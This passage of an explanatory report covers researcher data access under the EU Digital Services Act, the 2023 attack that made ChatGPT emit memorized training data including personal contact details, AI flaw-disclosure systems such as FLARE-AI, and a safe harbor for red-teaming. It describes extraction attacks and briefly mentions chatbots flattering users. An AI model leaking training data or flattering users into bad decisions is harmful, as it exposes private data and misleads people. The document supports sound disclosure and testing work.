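Some of the objections concerned paperwork. Both universities employed the researchers full time, but the documents meant to prove their status were not in English or Irish, the languages the Irish regulator accepts. The other objections were more substantial. The team's data security practices had satisfied research funders, but Goanta and Iamnitchi concluded that the burden of proof for this application was considerably higher. They now recommend treating an application as a legal filing by the university, with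 its lawyers and security officers involved from the start.

Early applicants also had less guidance than later ones, because Coimisiún na Meán didn't publish its guide for applicants until February 2026, the month of the rejection. Goanta and Iamnitchi blame themselves for applying too soon, which seems a little harsh. The total of 49 applications doesn't show how many were weak and how many were still awaiting a decision. Weller described regulators going through several rounds of questions with applicants before considering approval, so better applications alone may not produce quick decisions.

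Ireland's regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, handles much of the work of reviewing applications. Ireland was responsible for 15 of the 25 designated services at the time of the regulator's *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025). A poorly prepared application therefore takes time that the regulator could have spent on another researcher's.

### The Commission's case against X

The public-data route has a longer enforcement record. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million in its first decision that a company had violated the Act. *Why Better Platform Data Won't Show Regulators What They Need to See* (Stravato Emes, 2026) reports that €40 million of the fine was for one of the three findings, which concerned researchers' access to public data. X had accepted 4.7% of the requests it received.

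Marsh and Seiling (2026) report in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* that the access X offered to the researchers it accepted was equivalent to a commercial package costing at least $5,000 a month.

The reasoning in the decision may matter more to researchers than the fine. *Digital Services Act*, an article in the German publication netzpolitik.org, summarizes several of the Commission's interpretations. A platform that takes more than two months to handle a request has delayed it unduly. It may not require researchers to prove that the data could be used only to study systemic risk. It also may not use its terms of service to ban eligible researchers from scraping, the automated collection of public pages, and they don't need its permission first. This protection for scraping covers only public data and research on risks in the EU. The NYU team's lawyers had asked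 Facebook for a similar exception to its terms in 2021.

X had to change its practices as well as pay. The Commission rejected its first proposals and accepted revised ones on July 15, 2026. X agreed to state in its terms that eligible researchers may scrape public data, to process applications faster, and to provide free access to its programming interface in appropriate volumes. Samuel (2026), in *X's Data Access Remedies*, welcomes the commitments but points out that the public knows few details and has not been told what the new vetting process will look like. He suggests that researchers test X's compliance by applying for data access and recording what happens.

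Such records already exist, though they contain only the cases that researchers choose to report. The DSA 40 Data Access Collaboratory, a project linked to the Weizenbaum Institute, collects researchers' correspondence with platforms. Samuel reports that X had not granted any researcher direct access in the cases the project had tracked. Bruns reports from an earlier talk that X had rejected about three-quarters of the applications in the tracker, while TikTok had approved about three-quarters. Both companies were applying the same law, so the difference suggests that a platform's attitude strongly affected the outcome.

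Approved researchers may still not get usable data. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok and Meta had failed to give researchers adequate access to public data. Preliminary findings do not establish a violation, and the companies can respond to them. The Commission's May 2026 review of its enforcement on public data listed two results, the decision against X and commitments from the Chinese retailer AliExpress.

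The data available through research interfaces has considerable gaps. Stravato Emes cites studies in which these interfaces left out about half of the content that users saw in Instagram's Explore feed and a quarter of the videos in TikTok's For You feed. In some audits, about a fifth of posts became inaccessible within weeks. A researcher who uses such an interface to measure how often users see false claims could get a precise but wrong answer.

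### Researchers in court

Researchers can go to court for access without waiting for the Commission. On February 17, 2026, a court in Berlin ordered X to give Democracy Reporting International (DRI), a nonprofit, quota-free access to public data until June 30 for research ahead of Hungary's elections. In *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data*, Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering (2026), who write from the winning side, read the ruling as confirming that Article 40(12) gives researchers a right of their own that they can enforce in the courts of the country where they are based.

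DRI had lost an earlier case over data on German elections because it waited too long to sue. German courts expect applicants for urgent orders to file within about one or two months of learning about the problem. Researchers who spend half a year answering a platform's questions may therefore be too late to get one. They also need a lawyer, and DRI had help from the Society for Civil Rights, a Berlin nonprofit.

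These victories don't directly apply to vetted access, where a regulator decides on applications. Goanta and Iamnitchi filed their application in the Netherlands, so they expected Dutch administrative law to govern it. They learned that the Dutch assessment was only a non-binding opinion and that Irish law would govern the procedure.

### ChatGPT as a search engine

On August 31, 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. It was the first AI chatbot to be designated, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*. OpenAI had reported that ChatGPT's search function averaged 159.1 million monthly EU users over the six months to March 2026, more than three times the threshold. The Act has no category for AI services, but the Commission reasoned that ChatGPT counts as a search engine because it answers users'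 queries, including by searching the web. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

The public-data route will probably be of little use for studying ChatGPT because, unlike public posts on a social network, conversations with a chatbot are private unless a user shares them. Outside researchers would therefore need vetted access for most of what they want to know, and no applications for it had been approved by mid-September.

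Vetted access could, in principle, help researchers estimate how many people a failure affects, which black-box testing can't do. A pharmacologist who has measured how often ChatGPT gives wrong medication doses could request the number of conversations about doses by month, country and model version, and use it to estimate how many people receive a wrong answer. The request would have a clear legal basis because harm to physical well-being is among the systemic risks. She wouldn't need to see any conversations, since OpenAI could count them for her, but she would have to trust its method of identifying the relevant ones unless she could check a sample in a secure environment.

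Requests for the conversations themselves would be much harder to justify, because users may be identifiable even after their names are removed. OpenAI may also dispute how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. OpenAI's user count was for the search function, while the Commission, in its reasoning, referred to prompts and queries in general. A conversation about a user's depression may involve no web search, so a designation limited to search might not cover it.

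Researchers who want to study AI search don't have to wait for ChatGPT to be designated, because Google Search and Microsoft's Bing already have been. Google and Microsoft have been adding AI to their search results, and researchers could apply for data on, for example, how often users reported an AI-generated answer as wrong.

### What remains outside

Article 40 doesn't cover most of the systems in this field. It doesn't apply to a chatbot without a designation, a hospital's sepsis model, or face-recognition software bought by a police force. A general-purpose AI model itself falls under a separate law, the EU's AI Act, and its code of practice. For designated services, Article 40 covers only research on systemic risks in the EU. Researchers may be based outside the EU, but a journalist or independent researcher who isn't affiliated with a research organization cannot become a vetted researcher.

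Article 40 also gives researchers a right to data but not a right to run experiments. Meta let researchers change what users saw in 2020, but no regulator can order a platform to do this. Researchers have asked for data on platforms' own tests of new features, and this data might partly fill the gap. Stravato Emes adds that platform data can show what a system did but not how it affected people. For example, a log may show that a teenager saw twenty videos about dieting, but not whether they affected her. Researchers would have to ask users or follow them over time to find out.

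### The American response

The US government and its allies in Congress have attacked the Act as censorship of Americans. On January 28, 2026, the Republican-led House Judiciary Committee published the Commission's decision against X, which it had obtained by subpoena, and called it the EU's "full secret censorship decision". A 160-page report and a hearing followed.

The charge of censorship does not fit the rules on researchers' access. Under the finding on access, X had to share public data that it already sold, and sharing data removes nobody's posts. Marsh and Seiling say the committee's report confused public with non-public data when it described the material as "coveted" back-end data. The objection is stronger against other parts of the Act. Platforms must reduce systemic risks, which include negative effects on "civic discourse", and a regulator could use that vague phrase to press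 a company to suppress lawful opinions. The regulator might use research done under Article 40 as evidence. Nearly half of the companies with designated services were not American in early 2026, according to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026), although American officials have complained that the Act targets US companies.

On December 23, 2025, less than three weeks after the fine against X, the State Department announced visa bans on five Europeans it accused of pressing American platforms to suppress American viewpoints. One was Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had championed the Act. The other four led nonprofits that study or campaign against online abuse and disinformation: Imran Ahmed of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, Clare Melford of the Global Disinformation Index, and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg and Josephine Ballon of HateAid in Germany.

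Ahmed, a British citizen and permanent US resident, sued the government, and within days a federal judge in New York temporarily barred it from detaining him. Earlier that month, Reuters had reported that the State Department had sent a cable instructing consular officers to check skilled-worker visa applicants for past work in content moderation, fact-checking and online safety. A European researcher with a legal right to a platform's data can now have reason to fear that if she uses the data, she will be denied a visa to attend a conference or take a job in the United States.

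## The ChatGPT memorization flaw and how flaws are reported

Publishing the error rates of a sepsis model or a face classifier doesn't help anyone misuse it, but describing some other flaws in a paper also shows attackers how to exploit them. In July 2023 a team from Google DeepMind and five universities found such a flaw in ChatGPT. They got the chatbot to output passages of its training data word for word, including people's contact details, using requests that any customer could send. They told OpenAI about the flaw and waited 90 days before publishing.

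### What the team extracted

Language models memorize some of the text they are trained on. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) calls a memorized passage extractable if someone who has never seen the training data can get the model to produce it verbatim. The researchers tested gpt-3.5-turbo, a ChatGPT model that OpenAI offered through its API.

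Queries costing $200 produced more than 10,000 different memorized passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. The passages included paragraphs from novels, whole poems, computer code and the abstract of a *Nature* paper. The team also checked 15,000 outputs for personal information, such as phone numbers and email addresses, and found memorized examples in 16.9% of them, although elsewhere the paper gives the number of people affected only as "dozens".

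The $200 of queries recovered only a fraction of the text that ChatGPT had memorized. Over 93% of the memorized passages turned up only once. Under the Good–Turing estimate, the chance that the next draw is something new is roughly the share of all draws so far that produced an item seen exactly once. The paper's figures therefore imply that at least about 70% of the next copied passages would have been new. Using a longer-range version of the estimate, the team calculated that at least 1.5 million 50-token sequences could be extracted (a token is a word or part of a word). They thought the true number was probably in the hundreds of millions, about a gigabyte of text. That figure assumes that ChatGPT would behave like an open model they had queried far more heavily, so it is only a rough guess.

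### How they knew the text was copied

A chatbot can invent a convincing phone number, so the team needed proof that the text was real. OpenAI had not published its training data, so they built a substitute by merging four public collections of text, mostly from the web, into one of nine terabytes. They counted an output as memorized only if it shared at least 50 consecutive tokens with something in the merged collection. To choose that length, they looked for accidental overlaps in news articles written after one of the original collections was made. Apart from direct quotations, they found none longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that number to be safe.

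Searching nine terabytes for every output would take far too long without an index. The team used a suffix array, which lists every position in the text in alphabetical order of the text that starts there, so a computer can look up a passage much as a reader looks up a word in a dictionary. The index took up 45 terabytes. Building it and running all the paper's searches took three weeks on a single very large machine in Google's cloud. Many university groups would struggle to pay for the equipment needed to prove the extraction at this scale, although extracting the data was cheap.

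The method undercounts memorization because the collection doesn't contain everything in OpenAI's training data. The team searched Google by hand for 494 outputs and found 150 online, while the collection contained only 70.

Seven of the ten authors were affiliated with Google DeepMind, and Google competes with OpenAI. But readers can check the result themselves by searching online for the 100 longest passages, which the paper prints.

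### Why the usual tests missed it

In standard tests, ChatGPT had appeared to reveal unusually little of its training data. Only 0.02% of 50 million output tokens belonged to a copied sequence, the lowest rate of any model in the study. The team's technique raised that rate about 150-fold.

A second common test gives the model the beginning of a training passage and checks whether it supplies the rest. Nasr and colleagues ran this test on the 1,000 longest passages they already knew ChatGPT had memorized. ChatGPT correctly produced the next 50 tokens in 3.5% of cases, while a related OpenAI model trained to follow instructions but not to hold conversations did so in 75%. The team argues that training the model to chat hid the memorized text without erasing it.

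An outsider with only the chat product could easily have concluded that there was almost no memorization to find, but OpenAI could run the same test on the base model, the version before any chat training. The team recommends that developers test the base model, the chat model and the finished service, because each can hide problems in the others.

Heavy use had not exposed the flaw either. The team wrote in a blog post about the study, *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT* (2023), that a hundred million people used the chatbot every week and that, as far as they could tell, nobody had noticed how much training data it could emit.

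### Blocking a technique and removing a flaw

The blog post distinguishes a vulnerability, a weakness in a system, from an exploit, a particular way to take advantage of it. The exploit here was one kind of request, which OpenAI could block with a filter or train the model to refuse. The vulnerability was that the model had memorized a lot of text and that its chat training could fail under unusual conditions. Blocking one kind of request leaves the memorized text in the model, where another technique might extract it.

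Removing the memorized text itself is much harder. Models tend to memorize what they see often, but in the open models that the team compared, training on deduplicated data reduced the total amount of extractable text only slightly. A developer that wants to remove memorized text may have to retrain the model, with no guarantee of success.

OpenAI appears to have blocked the exploit. The paper's acknowledgments thank the company for collaborating to mitigate the flaw but don't say what it changed. When a reporter tried the technique around the time of publication, ChatGPT refused, according to 404 Media's *Google Researchers' Attack Convinces ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data*. A writer for The Decoder tried a version of the model that Microsoft sold through its Azure cloud and reported that it still seemed to be affected. One person's trial is weak evidence, but the result is plausible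 because a filter on OpenAI's own service would not protect the same model when another company runs it.

Later work supports the team's warning about other techniques. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes two attacks, where the 2023 paper had one, and reports recovering thousands of training examples from commercial models including ChatGPT.

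### Why researchers wait, and why the wait must end

The team noticed the odd behavior on July 11, 2023, while working on something else. They did not understand it until July 31, when they matched some of the output to a public collection of training text. They sent OpenAI a draft of the paper on August 30 and published on November 28, 90 days later.

This was coordinated disclosure, a practice borrowed from software security and also followed by the *Gender Shades* auditors. It is meant to give the developer time to protect users before attackers learn of the flaw. The benefit was greater here than for the face-analysis audits, because early publication would have let anyone extract strangers' phone numbers.

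The delay helps only while the flaw stays secret, and this one was already partly public. In early August, several people independently came across the same behavior, and at least one posted about it publicly. Like the team at first, they didn't realize that the text came from the training data. If one of them had worked it out in September, OpenAI would have lost its remaining weeks of protection.

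If the developer decides when the delay ends, it can prevent publication by never declaring the flaw fixed. It has an obvious motive to do so when the finding is embarrassing and a more respectable one when the flaw is hard to repair. A deadline that the researchers set in advance removes this veto, since the developer then knows that the public will hear about the flaw whether or not it acts. Longpre and colleagues cite some evidence from software security that this works, in research where disclosure greatly sped up the release of patches. Ninety days is only a custom, though, and nobody chose it with language models in mind. It worked for OpenAI because the company could put a block in place in that time, but retraining a large model could take longer.

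Delaying disclosure of some flaws protects no one. A chatbot that flatters people into bad decisions harms them without any attacker, so a 90-day delay just leaves users without a warning for longer. The *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of Transluce, an organization that evaluates AI systems, distinguishes such behavioral flaws from security vulnerabilities and provides for advance notice where it is reasonably likely to reduce harm. Under the policy, a flaw counts as a security vulnerability only if it is clearly defined and widely agreed to be undesirable, attackers could use it to cause concrete harm soon, and a specific and feasible technical fix exists.

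The last condition is awkward to apply to the ChatGPT case. The exploit met it because OpenAI could block the requests, but the underlying memorization probably did not, because nobody had a fix. Delaying disclosure of the attack method therefore makes sense, but it is hard to see what a developer would gain from extra time to keep the general problem secret.

### Where software practice fits badly

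The same input usually triggers a software vulnerability every time until it is patched, but a language model may answer the same question differently each time. If a flaw appears in 2% of attempts, a developer who tries the reported request 50 times has about a 36% chance of never seeing it, and could easily dismiss a correct report. By the rule of three, ruling out a flaw that common takes about 150 attempts without seeing it, whether the developer is checking the original report or a repair. For this reason, Longpre and Appel recommend that reports of bad outputs say how often they appear for the relevant prompts.

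The developer may also have changed the model before anyone reads the report, in which case nobody outside can reproduce the problem.

People can also disagree about whether a behavior is a flaw. A stolen password is plainly a security failure, but whether a chatbot's answer to a political question is biased depends on what the developer intended and what the critic considers fair. In 2024, organizers at DEF CON, a large hacker conference, tried one solution. They gave participants documents describing a model's intended purpose and limits, participants submitted statistical evidence that the model did not conform to them, and an independent panel settled disputes. The exercise suggests that neutral judging is workable, at least when the company has agreed to it.

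Reporting is hardest when a flaw affects several companies' models at once, as many AI flaws do. A researcher who warns only one company puts the others' users at risk when she publishes, but warning twenty makes an early leak more likely. The technique used on ChatGPT did not seem to work on other companies' commercial models, but every model in the study had memorized some of its training data, and the team sent early drafts to the makers of several open models. Those makers could do less in response than OpenAI could, because they can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

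### Bounties and incident databases

Some developers pay outsiders to report flaws through bug bounties. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI run programs that cover AI products, and Anthropic opened an invitation-only program for model safety in 2024. These programs grew out of software security and still mostly focus on it. OpenAI's concentrates on security flaws in ChatGPT and its APIs. Google's accepts three of the four kinds of prompt attack that the company recognizes, and complaints about the content of answers go elsewhere. Bias and misinformation are usually out of scope, although Twitter once offered a bounty for evidence of bias in how its software cropped photographs. A physician who finds that a chatbot gives dangerous drug doses may therefore have no clear place to report the problem and receive no payment for doing so.

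Incident databases collect failures from many companies. The AI Incident Database gathers cases from the news, while the AI Vulnerability Database takes submissions from users. They help researchers find patterns, and a student can use them to learn what has gone wrong with hiring software without contacting a vendor. But researchers can't use them to measure how common a failure is. A database built from press coverage grows when journalists take an interest in a subject, even if the systems have not become worse.

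### The 2025 proposal

In 2025 Shayne Longpre and 33 co-authors proposed a common system for reporting flaws in general-purpose AI. The co-authors included academics, lawyers and people from companies such as Google and Microsoft. In Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws*, Longpre said that people either quietly email the developer about a flaw and never hear of it again, or post it on social media to shame the company. In his view, neither approach ensures that anyone fixes the flaw.

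As Longpre and Appel summarize it, the proposal has four parts:

- Researchers would fill in a standard flaw report. It would identify the system, the time, the behavior, the way to reproduce it and the policy it violates.
- Developers would publish rules of engagement for testing, and the legal safe harbor would cover researchers who follow them.
- Each developer would run a disclosure program with a broad scope. Researchers could report anonymously and stay in contact while the developer investigates, which a plain company email address does not allow.
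- A Disclosure Coordination Center would receive reports of flaws that affect many companies and pass them on to everyone concerned, from suppliers of training data to makers of apps.

The center would also set the disclosure period for sensitive flaws and handle developers' requests for more time. This is a sensible answer to the problem of the veto, because a single researcher may find it hard to refuse a large company that asks for another three months, especially if she hopes to work with it again. A center would not face that pressure. But the proposal gives the center no power to order a repair. Its main leverage would be the prospect of publication, which may not be enough when a flaw has no fix.

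### Twelve ways to report a flaw

To design a common form, Longpre and colleagues first compared 12 existing reporting systems, which they viewed between July 2025 and January 2026. In the table, "coordination" means that the operator has a process for sharing reports with other affected organizations.

| Reporting system | Covers | Anonymous reports | Coordination | Route to publication | Required fields | Total fields |
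|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (HackerOne) | Own systems | Yes | Yes | Yes | 5 | 9–20 |
| Google | Own systems | No | Yes | Yes | 8–9 | 10–12 |
| OpenAI, content reports | Own systems | No | No | No | 6–9 | 12–15 |
| OpenAI, security (Bugcrowd) | Own systems | No | Yes | Yes | 4 | 7 |
| CERT Coordination Center | Any | Yes | Yes | Yes | 13 | 23–29 |
| CISA (US cybersecurity agency) | Any | No | Yes | No | 18–20 | 28–45 |
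| MITRE ATLAS | Any | No | Yes | No | 15 | 53 |
| AI Vulnerability Database | Any | No | No | Yes | 6 | 13–19 |
| Mozilla 0DIN | Any | No | Yes | Yes | 9 | 10 |
| AI Incident Database | Any | Yes | No | Yes | 7 | 19 |
| AIAAIC | Any | No | No | Yes | 9 | 10 |
| OECD framework | Any | No | Yes | Yes | 7 | 29 |

Three systems accept anonymous reports, nine offer a route to publication and eight coordinate with other organizations. Only Anthropic's form and the one at the CERT Coordination Center, a long-established clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities at Carnegie Mellon University, do all three. The OECD's framework is not yet a form the public can use.

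OpenAI's security form provides a route to publication and a process for coordination, but its form for harmful content provides neither. A researcher reporting a privacy leak would therefore face different terms from one reporting a dangerous medical answer.

Companies that have a formal process for coordination may not use it often. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors. Only the CERT and Google forms included a question about whether the reporter had disclosed the flaw publicly or planned to, which a recipient needs to know to judge how urgent a report is.

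### How FLARE-AI works

This comparison led to a tool called FLARE-AI. Between June and August 2025, its designers consulted 49 people from 32 organizations. They included 14 academics and nine employees of AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, but few people from outside North America and Europe. Some security researchers tried early versions by filing reports about real flaws they had found.

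People who report flaws wanted a short form, but those who receive the reports wanted details. The designers compromised with six required fields and a total of 17 to 30, depending on which fields earlier answers make relevant. The consultation also led the designers to ask separately about harm to individuals and to society, since slight flattery may barely matter to one user but become serious across millions.

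The form has eight steps. The first asks whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Possessing such material can be a crime, so a "yes" to the last question stops the form and directs the user to the proper authorities. The other two answers determine whether the report is classified as a real-world incident, a security incident, a vulnerability or a hazard.

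In the next step, the user names the affected system and can add contact details. The middle steps cover details such as the kind of harm, a description, the evidence and any plans to publish. In the last step, the user downloads the report as a file that other organizations' software can read, and chooses who should receive it. FLARE-AI preselects recipients based on the answers. By default it keeps no copy, so a researcher can fill in the form and send the file herself, or not send it at all. The tool has no way to publish reports itself, so the researcher decides whether to publish.

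The designers' paper includes a sample report about an attack that recovered part of the internal structure of OpenAI models through the API. The reporter says that the flaw has caused harm and that a malicious person could use it. She names GPT-3.5-Turbo as the affected system, rates the severity as high, says she found the flaw by testing with black-box access, and explains how to reproduce it. She plans to disclose it within 30 days instead of the usual 90. The form turns her answers into a structured file. The list of recipients includes OpenAI, because the report names one of its models, and a coordinator such as CERT, because the report describes a security flaw.

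The report would go into VINCE, the platform CERT already uses for software vulnerabilities. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, specialists would review it and, if they thought it warranted action, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. They could also give the flaw a CVE number, the standard identifier for a software vulnerability, and publish a note about it. This would address the problem of shared flaws, because CERT can look for the same weakness in products the reporter has never used.

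The sample also shows that a form can't prevent inconsistent answers. It lists GPT-3.5-Turbo as the affected system, but the description reports results for two other models, ada and babbage. It also lists harm as having occurred, but describes a researcher's test. The recipient would probably have to write back for clarification, which would be possible only if the reporter had left an address.

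One field could also get the reporter into trouble, because in it she writes that the attack may violate terms of service on reverse engineering. The designers changed the field's label from "policy violations" to "potential policy violations" because the original sounded like an admission of wrongdoing. Even with the gentler label, she has told the company in writing that her test may have broken its rules, which is risky unless she is protected from lawsuits and account bans.

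### Use since the launch

*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) announced the tool on July 1, 2026. The tool was still a demonstration and delivered reports only to a few organizations that had agreed to receive them. Other users could download a report and a list of suggested recipients, but had to send the report themselves.

There appear to be no public figures on how many people have used FLARE-AI, how many reports reached a developer or how many led to a repair. Longpre and colleagues left its effect on reporting rates and triage speed to future research. The consultation shows that experts helped shape the form and that many saw a need for it, but that is weaker evidence than a record of fixed flaws. Because FLARE-AI keeps no copies by default, its designers will depend on recipients to learn what happened to most reports.

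An easier form may bring more reports than recipients can handle. AI tools have made it easy to produce bug reports, including false ones. According to *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports* (Ng, 2026), HackerOne, which hosts Anthropic's reporting form, received 22% more reports in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second. It began using AI agents to close obvious spam and duplicates, and requiring researchers to verify their identities. It's unclear whether the identity check applies to Anthropic's form, but if it does, one of the three anonymous routes in the survey is no longer anonymous.

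Apple limited the number of reports a researcher may submit, which prevented an Italian startup from reporting a serious flaw it had found in macOS, according to The Decoder's *A real macOS flaw worth $200K went unreported*. This case concerns ordinary software, but a tool that sends one report to a dozen organizations could multiply the burden of reviewing reports. But structured reports should be easier to sort, and their reproduction steps help recipients quickly reject invented flaws.

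### What becomes of a report

A report can have lasting value if the developer turns it into a regression test, which engineers repeat on each new version to check that an old fault has not returned. It can also lead to a published evaluation that lets outsiders compare models. There is hardly any public data on how often either happens for AI flaws. The 12 reporting systems in the survey differ in the information they collect and in who is notified, but the survey did not measure how many reports led to a repair.

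Even in the well-documented ChatGPT case, little is publicly known about what happened after publication. Reporters' trials suggest that OpenAI blocked the technique on its own service, but there is no public information on whether the company added it to the tests for later models. There is also no good public account of how developers in general now test for memorization. Nasr and colleagues assumed that OpenAI had done some privacy testing before it launched gpt-3.5-turbo, since it had described such work for other products, but the company had published no paper about how it created that model.

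A US bill would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write standards for flaw reports and maintain a central database, according to El Destape's *La herramienta que las tecnológicas no quieren que conozcas*. This database could begin to fill the gap if developers had to record what they did about each report and how they tested the fix.

If a test only repeated the blocked requests, the model would pass for as long as the block held, however much it had memorized. Giving the chat model the beginnings of known passages would be little better, since in 2023 that method missed more than 90% of the text ChatGPT was already known to have memorized. The team's results suggest also testing the base model, which usually only the developer can do.

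## The safe harbor proposal and the law on testing AI systems

Looking for flaws in a chatbot can mean breaking its terms of service, which commonly forbid users to get around its safeguards. In March 2024, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, by Longpre, Kapoor and 21 colleagues, argued that researchers need AI companies to promise not to sue people or close their accounts for good-faith testing. Red teaming here means deliberately attacking a released system to find its flaws. Other researchers could sign an open letter that accompanied the paper.

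### Bans and fears

Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney while doing public-interest work. Midjourney, which sells an image generator, had suspended the most. The paper gives few details, to protect the researchers' anonymity, so readers can't tell how many bans there were or what prompted them.

In one public case, Reid Southen, an artist and co-author of the paper, reported with Gary Marcus that Midjourney had a "visual plagiarism problem". After Southen first posted his results, Midjourney banned him twice and added a warning of legal action to its terms. He opened two more accounts to finish the project, and Midjourney banned those too and kept the subscription fees. In its terms, Midjourney told users who knowingly infringe copyright and cost the company money that "we're going to come find You and collect that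 money from You".

Fear of a ban can also change research before any company reacts. The safe harbor proposal relays accounts from fellow researchers who chose milder tests, such as text instead of offensive images, shared sensitive findings only with close contacts, or waited to see what happened to whoever went first. A ban can disrupt more than one study, because a researcher may need the same account for all her other work. Many researchers tested Meta's Llama models partly because they could download them and had no account to lose.

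This evidence comes from informal conversations with people who did the research anyway, so it leaves out anyone who gave up at the start and may understate the problem. But the paper also argues for a remedy, and it acknowledges that OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely.

### The two promises

Under the legal safe harbor, a company would treat research as authorized under computer-crime law if the research followed the company's published rules for testing and disclosure. The company would also give up claims under section 1201 of US copyright law and waive its terms of service as far as the research required. If someone else sued a researcher, the company would make it known that the researcher had acted in good faith.

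Under the technical safe harbor, the company would make all reasonable efforts not to penalize researchers' accounts. It would let anyone it suspended appeal, and would restore their account if their research proved legitimate. It would not be allowed to use the possibility that results might hurt its interests as a reason to restrict a study.

In return, researchers would test only the systems the rules cover, avoid harming users or disrupting the service, and report flaws promptly. They would keep the details of a flaw confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. A researcher who came across someone else's private data would have to stop testing, report it and delete any copies.

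Both promises would cover any behavior that the company's usage policy prohibits, including hate speech and dangerous advice. They would also end the company's power to decide alone who had acted in good faith, so a researcher could justify her conduct in court. Meta and Anthropic had reserved "final and sole discretion" to judge good faith, which left a researcher with little protection once she had embarrassed the company.

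However, no company can waive criminal law. A researcher who tests whether an image generator will produce child sexual abuse material may commit a crime if it does. Longpre and colleagues suggest that governments write separate protections for this kind of testing, possibly in statute.

### Telling researchers from attackers

Criminals would find it hard to abuse the legal safe harbor by claiming to be researchers, because a court or company would apply it after the fact, based on what the person did. Someone who stole user data or sold a working attack would have broken the conditions and would not be protected.

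The objection is stronger against the technical safe harbor, because the company has to decide about an account while the testing is still going on. Suppose 100,000 accounts send a chatbot prompts designed to defeat its safeguards in one month, and 500 of them belong to researchers. An automated system that bans all 100,000 is right 99.5% of the time but bans every researcher. The company can't identify the 500 from their prompts alone, because a researcher studying an attack sends much the same text as an attacker.

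Longpre and colleagues propose that universities or other trusted organizations identify them instead. A university would review a project and give the team an API key, a credential that lets a program use the model. The company would know that the key belonged to an approved project and could trace any misuse to the university, which would be responsible for it. Longpre and colleagues suggest starting with the National AI Research Resource, a US program through which AI developers already give researchers credits. They compare the arrangement to the one for Meta's 2020 election data, which outside researchers obtain through the University of Michigan.

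This would shift much of the work of vetting from the companies to universities. The proposal assumes that partner organizations will accept the work in exchange for wider access. That seems optimistic for smaller institutions, since a university would need people who can judge a plan to attack a chatbot and would be responsible for a doctoral student's mistakes.

Vetting can also favor insiders. "A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" criticizes companies' own access programs for already doing this. Researchers had the strong impression that knowing OpenAI employees helped, while people without connections sometimes never received an answer. University review would reduce the company's influence over individual applications, but the company could still choose friendly universities as partners, as the paper acknowledges. University review would also do little for an artist like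 Southen unless a nonprofit agreed to vouch for him.

For companies that refuse to share the decision, the safe harbor proposal includes a smaller reform, a published appeals process with clear criteria, a deadline and a reason for each outcome. This helps only after a suspension has interrupted the work, but it requires no new institution and would let outsiders see whether a company tends to suspend its critics.

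### What developers allowed in March 2024

The paper and its authors' post for the Knight First Amendment Institute compare the protections that companies offered when the letter appeared.

| Company | Research it protected or allowed | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security research, "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" | Unclear which activities these terms covered |
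| Cohere | Stress tests and adversarial attacks through its API, with appropriate disclosure | No explicit legal promise |
| Anthropic | Traditional security research | The company alone judged good faith |
| Meta | Traditional security research | The company alone judged good faith |
| Google | Traditional security research | Did not extend to wider safety research |

OpenAI added the two wider categories after reading an early draft of the proposal, which is good evidence that the proposal influenced at least one company. The paper found signs of an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification for enforcement.

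Companies revise these policies often and without much notice, so the table records them only as they stood in one month. A team planning a test needs to read the current terms and keep a dated copy, in case the company changes them before the paper is published.

### Computer-crime law

The main US law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prohibits accessing a computer without authorization or in excess of it. Violators can face criminal charges, and some victims can sue. For years it was unclear whether breaking a website's terms made a visitor's access unauthorized. If it did, a researcher who broke a hiring site's terms by giving a false name could have committed a crime.

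Academics who study online discrimination challenged the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in *Sandvig v. Barr*. They planned to create fictitious accounts on hiring websites to see whether the sites treated similar people differently, but the sites' terms prohibited false information. In March 2020, a federal court in Washington, D.C., concluded that violating a consumer website's terms was not in itself a crime under the Act. This meant the planned research no longer risked prosecution under that law, so the court dismissed the case.

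The US Supreme Court narrowed the Act further in *Van Buren v. United States* in June 2021. A Georgia police sergeant had used his own valid login to look up a license plate for money. The Court held that a person exceeds authorized access by entering parts of a computer that are off limits to him, such as particular files or databases. Obtaining information he is otherwise allowed to access doesn't count, even if his purpose is improper. The Court left open whether contracts, as well as technical barriers, can make an area off limits.

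This is reassuring for most tests of a chatbot, because a customer who types an unusual prompt is using a service that is open to her. Her legal position would be much weaker if the prompt made the system return another customer's files, which are plainly off limits to her.

The Justice Department further reduced the risk in May 2022 with a policy that "good-faith security research should not be charged", as quoted by Longpre and colleagues. The policy defines such research as testing, investigating or correcting a security flaw in a way designed to avoid harm. Information from the research must be used "primarily to promote security or safety". A study of racial bias doesn't obviously fit a definition built around security flaws. But under the same policy, breaking a site's terms, for example by creating a fictional account on a hiring site, was not enough for federal charges.

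A later administration can withdraw a charging policy, and this one does not bind state prosecutors or companies that sue. The department showed some interest in wider AI research two years later, when its computer-crime section wrote to the Copyright Office about the value of studying whether AI systems are trustworthy and safe.

### Contract law and account bans

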